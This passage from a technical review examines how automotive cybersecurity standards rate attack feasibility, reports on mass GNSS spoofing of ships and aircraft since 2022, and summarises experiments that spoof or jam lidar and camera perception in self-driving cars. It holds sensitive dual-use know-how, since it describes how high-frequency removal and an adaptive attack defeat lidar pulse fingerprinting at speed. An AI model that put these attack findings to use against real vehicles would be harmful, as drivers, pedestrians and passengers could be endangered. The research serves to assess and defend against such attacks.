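where V stands for the attack vector, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the privileges the attacker needs on the system and U for whether a user has to do something. A higher E means an easier attack. The simplest method uses the attack vector alone. An attack over a network gets a high rating, one from an adjacent position medium, one that needs local access low, and one that needs physical access very low.

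A roadside laser fits none of these categories well. The attacker does not touch the car, which suggests "adjacent", but that category describes neighbours on a shared network. An analyst could also call the attack "physical", since it acts on hardware, and this choice affects the rating more than any property of the lidar does.

| Method | Assumption about the laser | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
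| Attack potential | Moderate window, 18 points | Medium |
| Attack potential | Difficult window, 24 points | Low |
| CVSS | Adjacent, high complexity, E = 1.62 | Low |
| CVSS | Physical, high complexity, E = 0.52 | Very low |
| Attack vector | Adjacent | Medium |
| Attack vector | Physical | Very low |

Breier and Hou prove that CVSS cannot rate a physical attack above very low. Even with the most favourable values for the other three factors, E reaches only 0.91, which is within the very low class because that class extends to 1.05. A manufacturer that classifies laser attacks as physical would therefore rate a lidar with no protection the same as one that had resisted every attack in a laboratory.

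Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, write as assessors who check companies' work against the standard. They expect the three methods to rate the same attack differently, although a company may use any of them. They also expect experts to disagree about the inputs, even with a numerical scale.

Röttgermann and colleagues compared attack potential with HEAVENS, an older automotive method that leaves out elapsed time. To make the comparison possible, they set elapsed time to half the sum of the other four factors. Across all 256 combinations of those factors, the two methods gave the same class 189 times and otherwise differed by one class. Because elapsed time was calculated from the other factors, the result leaves out any independent disagreement about time, which was B's second objection.

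Railway engineers use a coarser scale. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) describes a European specification, CLC/TS 50701, in which analysts rate exposure and vulnerability from 1 to 3 and calculate the likelihood as

L = exposure + vulnerability − 1

On this scale, a disagreement of one step changes the likelihood by one step out of five, so no single judgement can change the result as much as the one about elapsed time does. But the scale has little room to record why an attack is hard. A sensor that has to face the outside world would score high for exposure almost by definition, and three levels of vulnerability would have to cover everything else about the attack.

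### Whether the ratings are worth having

No manufacturer can test every part of a car against every published attack. Breier and Hou call such testing economically unrealistic even for attacks on the car's electronic control units alone. Without some rating, the choice of tests would depend on which attacks had been in the news or which ones the test laboratory was equipped for. Reviewers can also dispute a written rating. Assessor B's rating of "difficult" can be wrong, but anyone who reads the analysis can find it and ask for the evidence.

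The factors can also show that an attack adds no risk beyond what another attack already poses. Breier and Hou say one attack path dominates another if it can cause all the same damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. Someone who wants a car to brake can throw a cardboard box in front of it, which takes no laser or expertise. If a sudden stop is the only damage, the box dominates the laser, so the laser adds no risk. The box does not dominate a laser that makes a real pedestrian disappear from the point cloud, because a box cannot do that. The comparison also leaves out the attacker's own interests. Some attackers would accept much more work to use a laser because it leaves nothing behind on the road.

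The main objection to the ratings is that they are opinions. Benyahya and colleagues found that six of the seven steps in the existing ISO/SAE 21434 analysis depend on expert opinion. They propose an "objectivity index", which averages four scores between 0 and 1 for the experts' certainty, peer review, use of measurements and impartiality. Because the experts assign these scores themselves, a confident team with a mistaken view of lasers could still get a high index. Readers could at least see from the scores for peer review and measurement how the team had worked.

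Ratings also go out of date, often suddenly. The first person to attack a device may need months to find the right method, while someone who follows the published description may need a week. Breier and Hou rate both cases for an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a car's computer while it checks its software. With unlimited access, the first attacker's total is 27, which means very low feasibility, while a follower's is 11, which means high feasibility. Smart card evaluators rate the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 has no such distinction.

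Cars can stay on the road for well over a decade, so Breier and Hou would rate the follower from the start. They would also give a device no credit for resisting an attack until there is evidence that it does. Their rules cover attacks on computer hardware, and Breier and Hou state that sensor spoofing needs its own interpretation of feasibility, but the same reasoning is easy enough to apply. A data sheet listing random timing would then not be enough to earn a lidar points, and B would have to rate the attack as if the timing were regular until a test showed otherwise.

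This is deliberately pessimistic, so a manufacturer would have to pay for tests or countermeasures against some attacks that nobody could carry out on a road. The expense seems reasonable for an attack that could affect every car of a model, but harder to justify for one that works on a single parked car.

### Assurance levels and target ratings

A feasibility rating does not show how carefully anyone checked it. Since November 2022, the group behind ISO/SAE 21434 has been working on a supplement, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, that treats the care taken and the protection achieved separately. (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional standard.) In December 2025 Wooderson expected publication in early 2026. *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue page from the German standards institute DIN, lists a draft dated July 2026, and in October 2026 Breier and Hou described the document as still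 "under publication".

Cybersecurity assurance levels (CAL) determine how rigorously engineers have to work. An annex to ISO/SAE 21434 already contains four levels. Lightman, co-chair of the project group, writes in *Overview of PAS 8475* that the draft has three (basic, intermediate and advanced), which differ in the activities they require and in the depth, formality and independence of those activities. Each security goal gets a level, and the requirements derived from the goal inherit it.

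Wooderson (2025), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, proposes using the levels to decide who assesses the work. At the lowest level, no assessment would be needed. At the middle level, the assessor could not report to the same direct superior as the people who did the work. At the highest level, the assessor would have to be independent of their department, including its budget and its power to release the product.

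The same presentation gives examples of deeper testing, such as choosing test values on either side of a limit. This would improve spoofing tests. For example, testing jumps of 2.7 m and 2.8 m would show where the innovation gate in the first worked example stops protecting the vehicle.

In the existing annex's example, a goal's level depends on the impact and the attack vector, and a physical attack gets the lowest level available for its impact. An analyst who classes laser spoofing as physical would therefore underrate the attack and also assign less rigorous work to checking the rating.

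Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) expresses protection as the feasibility rating that an attack should have once the countermeasures are in place. It will probably appear only in an informative annex, so nobody would have to use it. In Lightman's example, a company buys a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. It gives the supplier a target of TAF 1 for the component's communication pathway, meaning that countermeasures must reduce the feasibility of a given attack path to medium. The supplier can choose how to do this, and the company does not have to reveal the design of the rest of the system.

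A target like this is easy to write into a contract, but it can also be easy to meet without changing the product. Suppose the customer accepts A's 18 points for the phantom car and asks the lidar's supplier to bring the feasibility down to low, which takes two more points. The supplier could redesign the lidar, or could argue that the attack requires one expert in optics and another in electronics, which raises expertise from 6 to 8 and the total to 20. To reach very low, the supplier would only have to argue that the attack takes more than a month. The customer should therefore ask for the test results behind each factor as well as the rating.

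### The same billboard under two standards

Safety engineers analyse many of the same failures under other standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken sensor or a software error. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation, such as a camera that misreads a sign in low sun. It excludes deliberate attacks, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers.

A spoofed scene can fall under either standard, depending on intent. In the experiment by Nassi and colleagues, a Tesla stopped for a stop sign that appeared in an advertisement on a digital billboard. The failure would belong under ISO 21448 if an advertiser had used the sign innocently, but as an attack it belongs under ISO/SAE 21434. A company may therefore have two teams, each with its own scale, analysing the same image and the same mistake by the car.

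The scales can also differ in what makes a problem serious. A hazard analysis under ISO 26262 rates the severity of the harm, how often the car is in the situation where it could occur, and whether the driver could still prevent it. A rare situation lowers the rating, which makes sense for accidents, but an attacker can wait for that situation or create it. In the attack by Shen and colleagues, the attacker waited for periods when the car's position estimate was uncertain.

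ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to set up communication between security and related disciplines, and suggests that they exchange information about threats and hazards. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) go further and propose a joint workflow in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*. The safety and security teams start from the same description of the system. They then identify hazards and threats side by side, rate each by its own method, and compare the resulting safety goals and security measures.

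They applied the workflow to five weaknesses of neural networks used for camera perception in highly automated cars. One is a lack of plausibility, where a network may confidently report something physically impossible, such as a pedestrian floating in the air. They judged its effect on safety to be fairly low, so a safety analysis alone might have given it little attention. They judged the security risk to be higher, because an attacker can provoke such errors on purpose.

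The ratings are open to question. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings rest on their own judgement. For false obstacles, they assume that a driver may regain control, which doesn't apply to a car without a driver. They rate an attack with a crafted object as medium because it needs physical access, but the attack-vector method would rate it very low for the same reason. Their workflow also joins ISO/SAE 21434 to ISO 26262 but not to ISO 21448, so it only partly solves the billboard problem, because a stop sign shown without malicious intent involves no fault in the car.

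Other documents cover parts of the gap. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, gives the most detailed guidance on the weaknesses of learned software, including redundancy and robustness tests. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, lists vulnerability to adversarial inputs as a problem and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that cyberattacks not impair the system, but lets manufacturers show this by complying with Regulation 155. A manufacturer that has given laser spoofing a very low rating under Regulation 155 can therefore rely on that rating under Regulation 157.

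### Levels for navigation receivers

Standards for satellite receivers take a different approach and specify how the equipment has to behave. The *Resilient PNT Conformance Framework* of the US Department of Homeland Security defines four levels. (PNT stands for positioning, navigation and timing.)

| Level | What the equipment has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Recover once the threat has gone |
| 2 | Keep providing a position or time during the threat, possibly with unlimited error |
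| 3 | Keep the error within a limit during the threat |
| 4 | Show no loss of performance during the threat |

The stationary agent from the earlier examples shows the difference between levels 2 and 3. With one spoofed position sensor, it performed at level 2. Adding an unspoofed second sensor of equal weight raised it to level 3, but the same equipment dropped back to level 2 once the filter gave the spoofed sensor more weight. Anyone claiming level 3 therefore needs to describe the attack and the receiver's state at the time.

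Europe's EN 16803 series, for satellite positioning in road transport, instead sets out a test in which laboratories replay recorded signals to a receiver and measure how far its output departs from a known reference. The third part of the series covers security, including jamming and spoofing. Results from different receivers are comparable because each receiver gets the same signals, but a replayed attack, like the Texas recordings, cannot respond to what the receiver does.

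The two approaches work better together than alone. A buyer could ask for level 3 behaviour in a named set of European tests, and would know how large the error may become and which attack produced it. The buyer would still have to judge whether a real attacker would limit himself to the recorded attack.

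## Mass spoofing of ships and aircraft since 2022

The standards for cars rate an attack by the effort it takes, but most of the spoofing on record since 2022 comes from armed forces, which have the resources for it. In an earlier case in June 2017, ships in the Black Sea near the Russian port of Novorossiysk reported GPS positions at an airport on land, and the US Maritime Administration warned other vessels about the interference. Spoofing on that scale was still unusual then, but by August 2024 false signals were reaching about 1,500 civil flights a day.

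Spoofing has grown mainly because of drones. Armies broadcast false satellite signals to divert drones and guided weapons, and any ordinary receiver within range picks up the same signals. Jamming spread first. According to a paper presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, detected jamming rose sharply in 2022, and both jamming and spoofing rose dramatically over the next three years.

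Spoofing began to disrupt airliners seriously in September 2023, around Baghdad. *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024), by OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in international flight operations, describes about 20 early reports. Aircraft clocks showed the wrong time, and some crews could no longer navigate without directions from air traffic control. Within a year spoofing had spread to the eastern Mediterranean, the Black Sea, the Baltic and the India-Pakistan border. Spoofing in the Black Sea area fell significantly in August 2024, when Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig that Russian forces had used for spoofing.

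Many of the false positions were at airports, such as Beirut or Simferopol in Crimea. A likely reason is that some commercial drones land if their software places them in the no-fly zone around an airport.

### What the aviation figures count

Two sets of figures dominate press coverage. Neither originated with ICAO, although news reports often credit it with both, as EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) does.

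An industry workgroup with 950 participants published its findings in OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the company SkAI Data Services used ADS-B messages, in which aircraft broadcast their own positions, to estimate the number of spoofed flights. ICAO circulated the workgroup's report to its member states in December 2024.

The other set belongs to IATA, the airlines' trade association, and combines incident reports from airlines with data recorded on board. *GPS Signal Interference Summary Report* (Faqir, 2025) presented it to an ICAO regional safety group in Doha. The group's own annual report (RASG-MID, 2025) carries a disclaimer that it uses third-party information and that ICAO does not guarantee its accuracy.

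| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 41,000 flights, 15 July to 15 August 2024 | OPSGROUP | Spoofed flights, estimated from ADS-B |
| 10,497 events, January 2023 to September 2024 | Faqir | Spoofing reported by airlines |
| 25,756 events, same period | Faqir | Jamming reported by airlines |
| 998,073 events, same period | Faqir | Losses of GPS signal in recorded flight data |
| 12,000 events in 2024, up from 3,200 in 2022 | Paper presented to ICAO | Interference reported in Europe |

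The often-quoted total of 36,253 interference events combines IATA's jamming and spoofing reports, and fewer than a third of those events were spoofing. OPSGROUP's estimate for a single month is almost four times the number of spoofing reports IATA collected in 21 months, so many crews evidently do not file a report.

The recorded data suggest the same. Aircraft lost the GPS signal about 80 times per 1,000 flights, while airlines reported interference 0.77 times per 1,000. The two rates are not directly comparable, because they cover different sets of flights and one flight can lose the signal several times. Signal losses are also a poor measure of spoofing, because a fully spoofed receiver still produces a position. Better evidence comes from Poland's air navigation agency, PANSA (2026), which compared pilots' reports with detected jamming and spoofing from December 2025 to May 2026. The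 reports amounted to 2.6% to 8.1% of the detected events.

Figures also change as people repeat them. OPSGROUP describes the rise from 300 to 1,500 spoofed flights a day as a 500% increase, but it is a 400% increase. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), from CANSO, the trade body for air traffic services, cites the same workgroup for a rise from 300 to more than 3,000 incidents a day, including jamming. The starting figure is also uncertain. OPSGROUP's July notice, *400% increase in GPS Spoofing; Workgroup established* (2024), gives 200 flights a day for the first quarter and 900 for the second, whereas the September report gives 300 a day for the whole half-year.

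All the sources agree that spoofing increased greatly, and there is no sign that it has stopped. Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026) reports that jamming rose 67% and spoofing 193% compared with 2023. In the Baltic region, six states told ICAO that Russian interference had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. That total does not separate jamming from spoofing.

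### The Gulf in early 2026

The United States and Israel began strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Within 24 hours, more than 1,100 ships in the Gulf had disrupted position data, according to *GPS Jamming Disrupts 1,100 Ships in the Middle East Gulf*, an analysis by the shipping intelligence firm Windward. That is roughly one in nine of the 10,000 or so vessels that operate in the area at any time. Tracking maps showed ships at an airport, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land, and hundreds of others appeared to move in circles. One large tanker waiting off Qatar appeared in six areas within a day.

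Lloyd's List's *War zone GNSS interference surges across the Middle East Gulf* gives a separate count by Lloyd's List Intelligence, which had logged 1,735 events affecting 655 ships by 3 March. Each event typically lasted three to four hours. Affected ships therefore averaged about 2.6 events, or roughly 8 to 11 hours of interference, in the first four days.

The two counts differ partly because Windward includes tugs and offshore vessels, while Lloyd's List Intelligence counts only cargo-carrying ships. Neither count separates jamming from spoofing. Windward calls all the interference jamming, but a ship that appears at an airport has a false position, which jamming alone does not usually produce. Both firms rely on the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their positions. A false AIS position can come from a spoofed receiver or from a crew that falsifies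 its own broadcasts, for instance to evade sanctions, so the counts may include some ships whose receivers were not attacked.

Later totals need similar care. Lloyd's List's *GNSS interference incidents in the Middle East Gulf are on the rise* reports 3,719 incidents and almost 2,700 vessels by 7 March. It gives 559 as both the number of incidents and the number of vessels for that day, so the larger total may count some ships more than once. Windward counted more than 1,650 affected ships that day.

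The worst period was fairly short. In an April advisory, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) called the interference sporadic and localised, and noted that AIS in the Gulf had improved since 15 March.

Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation told Lloyd's List that neighbouring states had most likely switched on their defences against Iranian drones, and that Iran was probably trying to deny the use of the Strait of Hormuz. If he is right, only some of the interference was aimed at ships and the rest affected them unintentionally, but a ship's receiver could not distinguish the two.

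### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah, in the Red Sea, on 10 May 2025. Before the grounding, its AIS position made large jumps and at one point was some 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea* (2025) says that the UK's maritime warning service had reported interference in the area in the preceding days. The salvage took more than five weeks.

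Commercial analysts attributed the grounding of the MSC Antonia to spoofing within days. *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025) reports that Windward thought spoofing was the likely cause. The data firm Pole Star Global concluded that fake signals had given the crew inaccurate positions. Some later accounts, including Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, present this as fact. But Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that the shipping company had not publicly confirmed it, and the shipowners' association BIMCO still writes that the ship "allegedly" grounded after spoofing. None of these accounts cites an official investigation.

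The AIS record is good evidence that the ship's position data were false, but weaker evidence that the false data caused the grounding, because no officer would steer by a chart that puts the ship 80 km inland. The crew may have followed a smaller, more believable error at another moment, or lost their usual means of navigation and then made an ordinary mistake. Down To Earth gives something like the second explanation, describing the crew as disoriented. To settle the question, investigators would need the ship's own recordings and the crew's account of what they were steering by.

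### How one false position spreads

A ship's AIS transmitter gets its position from the ship's satellite receiver, so a spoofed ship broadcasts a false position to every vessel nearby. Those vessels then show the ship in the wrong place on their charts, even if their own receivers work correctly. Kassas, in *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, calls the results "ghost ships". In *The Race to Cross the Strait of Hormuz* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026), Todd Humphreys, whose laboratory built the Texas test recordings, describes the effect on electronic charts there as chaos. An experienced crew on a single ship could navigate by eye, but the problem multiplies when many ships rebroadcast their errors.

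Crews can compare AIS with radar, which still shows where nearby ships really are. This check is not fully independent of GPS, which also sets ships' clocks and helps regulate their radar (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, 2026). Emergency equipment depends on GPS too. In Hunt's *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*, Faragher warned that if a sailor fell overboard in a spoofed area, their beacon would very probably transmit the wrong location.

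Aircraft have even more systems that use the receiver's output. ICAO's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)* describes how a false position can shift the map on the cockpit display and mislead pilots into leaving their route. The aircraft also broadcasts the false position over ADS-B, so air traffic controllers may receive it. A false time can break the data link between the aircraft and the ground, because both ends must be synchronized.

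The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground. If either is false, the system can alert the pilots to climb when there is no terrain in their path. *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* (Tong and Churchill, 2024) describes a "pull up" alert in a Boeing 777 at 32,000 feet over Pakistan. IATA's data contain 15,023 terrain warnings during cruise, when an airliner is normally far above any ground. The workgroup ranked this problem as its greatest safety concern. The warnings may remain unreliable after GPS returns, and pilots who have dismissed many false alerts may also dismiss a real one.

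Position errors can persist after spoofing stops because a receiver stores the satellites' orbital data. If the stored data are false, the receiver may appear to have recovered but still calculate wrong positions from genuine signals hours later. IATA (2024) examined about 370,000 flights and found that recovery took more than 30 minutes in a significant number of cases. Ground staff had to reset some receivers. An aircraft with degraded equipment may also be refused entry to oceanic airspace, so spoofing over the Black Sea can disrupt a flight across the Atlantic.

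Aircraft receivers have an integrity check designed to catch faults rather than spoofing. It recalculates the position with each satellite left out in turn, which exposes one bad satellite among several good ones. When all the signals are false but agree with each other, leaving one out doesn't change the position, so the check finds no error, as in the attack on power grids.

### Bystanders, long events and whole fleets

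OPSGROUP found no example of a targeted attack on a civil aircraft. Ratings based on an attacker's effort work poorly when the affected vehicle is not the target. On the car industry's attack-potential scale, an assessor might give a military spoofing system 19 points for development time, 8 for a team of experts and 9 for several pieces of bespoke equipment. The total, 36, corresponds to very low feasibility. But a vehicle in the area still receives the signal, because someone has already built the system for another purpose. For bystanders, it is more useful to measure how often vehicles travel through spoofed areas, which an operator can estimate from its routes.

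GPS interference also affects ships outside war zones. On 29 January 2026, at least seven ships approaching Los Angeles and Long Beach reported position jumps, and one appeared to exceed 100 knots. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, consider a scheduled GPS test the most likely source.

False positions in the field are often crude. Windward reported jumps averaging 6,300 km for early 2025, which any sensible innovation gate would reject. But if the false signal lasts for hours, a filter like ArduPilot's may eventually reset to the false position, and one that keeps rejecting it leaves a drone to drift on its motion sensors. A vehicle whose receiver raised the alarm correctly in all the Texas recordings, which last only minutes, could still be lost or stranded during a three-hour event.

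Spoofing many vehicles at once also defeats defences that assume most other vehicles report accurate data. Spoofing from a crude transmitter is easier to detect, though, because it tends to make every ship appear to be at the same spot. Fallback plans need testing at this scale too. Air traffic control can guide one lost aircraft much more easily than fifty, and a remote operator who can rescue one stopped robotaxi may not be able to rescue a whole fleet.

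A test suite built around one covert attacker and one target covers none of this. It would need to add tests that expose several vehicles together to long, obvious spoofing, preferably after a period of jamming, and continue measurements after the false signal stops. Such tests are technically easier than a carry-off attack because the false signals do not have to be aligned with the real ones.

The recorded incidents do not justify leaving covert attackers out of assurance tests, however. Analysts find spoofing in ADS-B and AIS data mainly because positions jump, cluster or circle, and OPSGROUP warns that the true number of spoofed flights could be significantly higher. A slow, plausible drift would leave none of these signs. When the Texas team diverted a yacht in 2013, an analyst who saw only its reported position would have concluded that it was following its planned route.

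## Whole-vehicle and commercial-product tests since 2022

Covert attacks leave few traces in field data, so most evidence about them comes from experiments. Until 2022, most experiments on self-driving cars examined only the component under attack. Researchers measured how often a detector missed a stop sign or reported a nonexistent car, but usually not whether the vehicle would then have behaved dangerously.

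*SoK: On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 53 papers containing 63 attacks and defences. Only 16 of the 63 had a system-level test, in which the complete driving software controls a real or simulated vehicle. Among attacks on camera object detection, the most studied target, only 7% had one. By contrast, every drone attack in a comparable survey had a system-level test. Cost is a likely reason, because a small drone is cheap to replace and a self-driving test car costs about $250,000.

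In the same year, Xu and colleagues traced the routes by which false sensor data could lead to a dangerous movement and listed 103 ways to attack them. Earlier work had demonstrated only 26. Xu and colleagues thought most of the other 77 would be easy to carry out with similar techniques.

### Why a car may stop for a hidden sign

Shen, Wang and colleagues reproduced three published attacks that use printed patterns to hide a stop sign from a camera, and tested them in a simulator at five speeds from 10 to 30 mph, in three kinds of weather and three kinds of light. All three attacks did very well on the usual component-level measures. One, ShapeShifter, hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m. At 10 mph, each of the other two hid it for 50 frames in a row.

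Even so, those two attacks never made the car cross the stop line. ShapeShifter made it cross only at 10 mph. The car's tracking software had already registered the sign from further away and kept it in memory after the detector lost it.

Suppose a tracker drops an object after 60 missed frames in a row, or two seconds at 30 frames a second, and an attack hides the sign only within 10 m. A car at a steady 10 mph takes 2.2 seconds to cover that distance, so the tracker drops the sign just before the car reaches it. At 15 mph the car takes 1.5 seconds, so the tracker still holds the sign when the car arrives. A single detection also restarts the count. If each frame independently has a 98% chance of missing the sign, the chance of 60 misses in a row is only about 30%.

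The result depends on the tracker's settings, and a tracker with a shorter memory would have made the attacks look more dangerous. Manufacturers can't choose a very long memory, because the car would then keep reacting to objects that are gone.

Component tests are still useful because they are easy enough to repeat thousands of times and can reveal weaknesses that the rest of the software hides. A later update to the tracker could expose such a weakness. Past judgements about what is practical have also turned out to be wrong. Shen, Wang and colleagues recall a 2017 paper claiming there was no need to worry about such attacks on object detection in self-driving cars. Within a year, two other papers had demonstrated physical attacks.

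### Following an error through the software

It helps to know which attacks could plausibly affect the vehicle's movement before paying for a full test. Zhang and colleagues draw an error propagation graph for each attack, which runs from the physical attack, through the software errors it causes, to an effect such as braking or a collision. Each arrow has a condition that must hold for the error to reach the next stage, and many of these conditions use three attributes.

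| Attribute | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker does not control the error | The attacker aims for a particular error, with considerable uncertainty | The attacker controls the error reliably |
| Continuity | The error lasts one frame | It affects several frames, but not consistently | It occurs in every frame |
| Intensity | It looks like an ordinary fault | It is noticeable but has limited effect | It clearly exceeds ordinary faults |

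The graph also records whether the victim is moving, whether the false object changes over time, and how far it is from the victim.

In one of their examples, a laser adds a false car to lidar data. The false detection could directly cause hard braking, but a car brakes hard only for something close. Faking an object within 5 m is difficult on a modern lidar because a real object at that distance returns a dense cloud of points.

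The other route starts with a false car at medium distance that appears to move. If the attack succeeds in 80% of frames, it has medium continuity, which is enough for the tracker to fill the gaps and raise the continuity to high. The prediction software, which needs high continuity and a moving object, then extends the false car's path into the victim's lane, and the planner brakes for a collision predicted to happen soon.

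For example, a car travels at 15 m/s and the false car appears 30 m ahead and 3 m to one side, drifting towards the lane at 1.5 m/s. The prediction software expects the two to meet in two seconds. But the attacker has to move the points smoothly, because a sideways jump of 15 cm between frames a tenth of a second apart would alone look like a speed of 1.5 m/s.

Real driving software may block this route. Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. Researchers have attacked a neural prediction model that Apollo uses only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. On other roads, Apollo bases its prediction mainly on the lane layout, so it might expect the false car to stay in its lane. An experiment that connects a detector directly to a neural predictor would miss these effects.

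The graphs also include a condition for sensor fusion, often written as "LiDAR dominates sensor fusion". This assumption is untested for most attacks because researchers had evaluated only 4 of the 59 detection or localization attacks against fusion.

The graphs are qualitative. Two experts draw each one by hand separately, then agree on a common version. Zhang and colleagues also asked 15 security researchers to review graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six criteria, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs handled uncertainty. These ratings are evidence that the graphs represent the papers faithfully, but they don't establish how a car would behave. The graphs also give no probability that an attack will succeed, and Zhang and colleagues say the graphs should complement realistic experiments.

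### Newer lidars

The difficulty with close objects became clear when researchers tested more lidars. Earlier spoofing studies had relied on a single model, the Velodyne VLP-16. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) measured attacks on nine popular lidars from two generations, using three major types of object detector trained on five datasets.

Researchers built a better spoofer and confirmed that an attacker could do what earlier papers had assumed, at least on the VLP-16. An earlier version of their paper, *Revisiting LiDAR Spoofing Attack Capabilities against Object Detection*, reports that those assumptions failed on the other eight lidars, all of them newer. One reason is random timing, which scatters false points meant to form a pattern. The 2019 and 2020 attacks on neural networks are therefore weak evidence of whether a car with one of these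 lidars is vulnerable, even if its network has the same weakness.

The study also identified high-frequency removal, an attack that works without synchronization. The attacker sends pulses much faster than the lidar does, so false returns arrive whenever the lidar is detecting returns. The points in that direction scatter at random, and the real object disappears among them. IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Tech Vulnerable to Attack, Study Finds* reported that the newer lidars largely prevented false objects, but that removal worked on both generations.

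This attack is closer to jamming than to spoofing because the attacker does not choose where the false points appear. A threat model that leaves out jamming could therefore miss it. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) argues that existing countermeasures still cannot prevent serious failures such as missed pedestrians. Software that examines only the point cloud has too little information to recover the scene once the points are random.

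Pulse fingerprinting gave more protection. A lidar with this feature marks its own pulses, for example by sending them in pairs with a varying gap, and ignores returns that don't match. Manufacturers introduced it to stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with each other. The marking must be simple, because extra pulses use more laser power, which could harm people's eyes or shorten the lidar's range.

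### A laser aimed at a moving car

A removal attack has to continue for many frames, so it was unclear whether anyone could carry one out on a car in traffic. Earlier tests had only reached targets moving at 5 km/h or less, at distances of up to 15 m. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside system that finds a lidar and follows it automatically.

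The team tested the attack on a private road, where a car with a lidar on its roof approached from about 110 m away at up to 60 km/h. A pedestrian stood 10 m from the laser and 2 m to the side of the lane. The team attacked the Livox Horizon, a newer lidar, with ordinary high-frequency removal. Against the Hesai AT128, which has pulse fingerprinting, the team used an adaptive version of the attack that requires some knowledge of how the lidar scans.

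The table gives the attack's success rate at 60 km/h, and how often the detector found the pedestrian when there was no attack.

| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack success | Horizon, detection without attack | AT128, attack success | AT128, detection without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 89% | 100% | 70% |
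| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 87% | 53% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 100% | 50% | 49% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 100% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 32% |

The attack was not noticeably less successful at higher speeds. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 m at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. In tests on the Horizon, the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously from 70 m away to 20 m away, a distance the car covers in three seconds at that speed. Unlike the stop-sign attacks, it began while the pedestrian was still far away, so a tracker would have had few earlier detections to use.

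The AT128 results are harder to interpret. The team attributes the falling success rate mainly to moments when its equipment failed to pick up the lidar's pulses. But the detector also performed poorly without an attack, finding the pedestrian only about half the time between 10 and 40 m. The 50% success rate at 20–30 m is therefore weak evidence of the attack's effect.

The team's stationary tests gave better evidence that fingerprinting can be defeated. Indoors, ordinary removal eliminated at most about 20% of the points on two fingerprinted lidars, the AT128 and the Hesai XT32. The adaptive attack eliminated 100% on the AT128 and 96% on the XT32. Outdoors, it hid a real car 12 m from the XT32 with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds. Fingerprinting therefore stops an attacker who knows nothing about the lidar's scan, but not necessarily one who has studied the same lidar model.

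Older lidars were also more exposed than researchers had assumed. Sun and colleagues had limited their attacker to 200 false points on a VLP-16. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues injected an average of 1,016 points into the data of a Velodyne VLP-32c on a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h when the false wall was 20 to 30 m ahead, and 248 when it was 50 to 60 m ahead. The VLP-32c has twice as many laser channels as the VLP-16, so the comparison is not exact, but a defence that relies on false objects containing few points needs new tests.

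In all these high-speed runs, the team measured the output of the lidar and detector, and no driving software controlled the car. For a system-level test, they used a small autonomous vehicle with a VLP-32c lidar and Autoware.ai, an open-source driving system. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable model of an SUV. Under the removal attack, it drove into the model at 5 km/h. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there throughout the attack.

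The team infers that a fast autonomous car would also crash. This is plausible, but no run combined high speed with software control. The low speed made the attack harder in one respect, because a vehicle at 5 km/h can stop in well under a metre, so the attack has to continue almost until impact. At 60 km/h, it can end 20 m before the obstacle.

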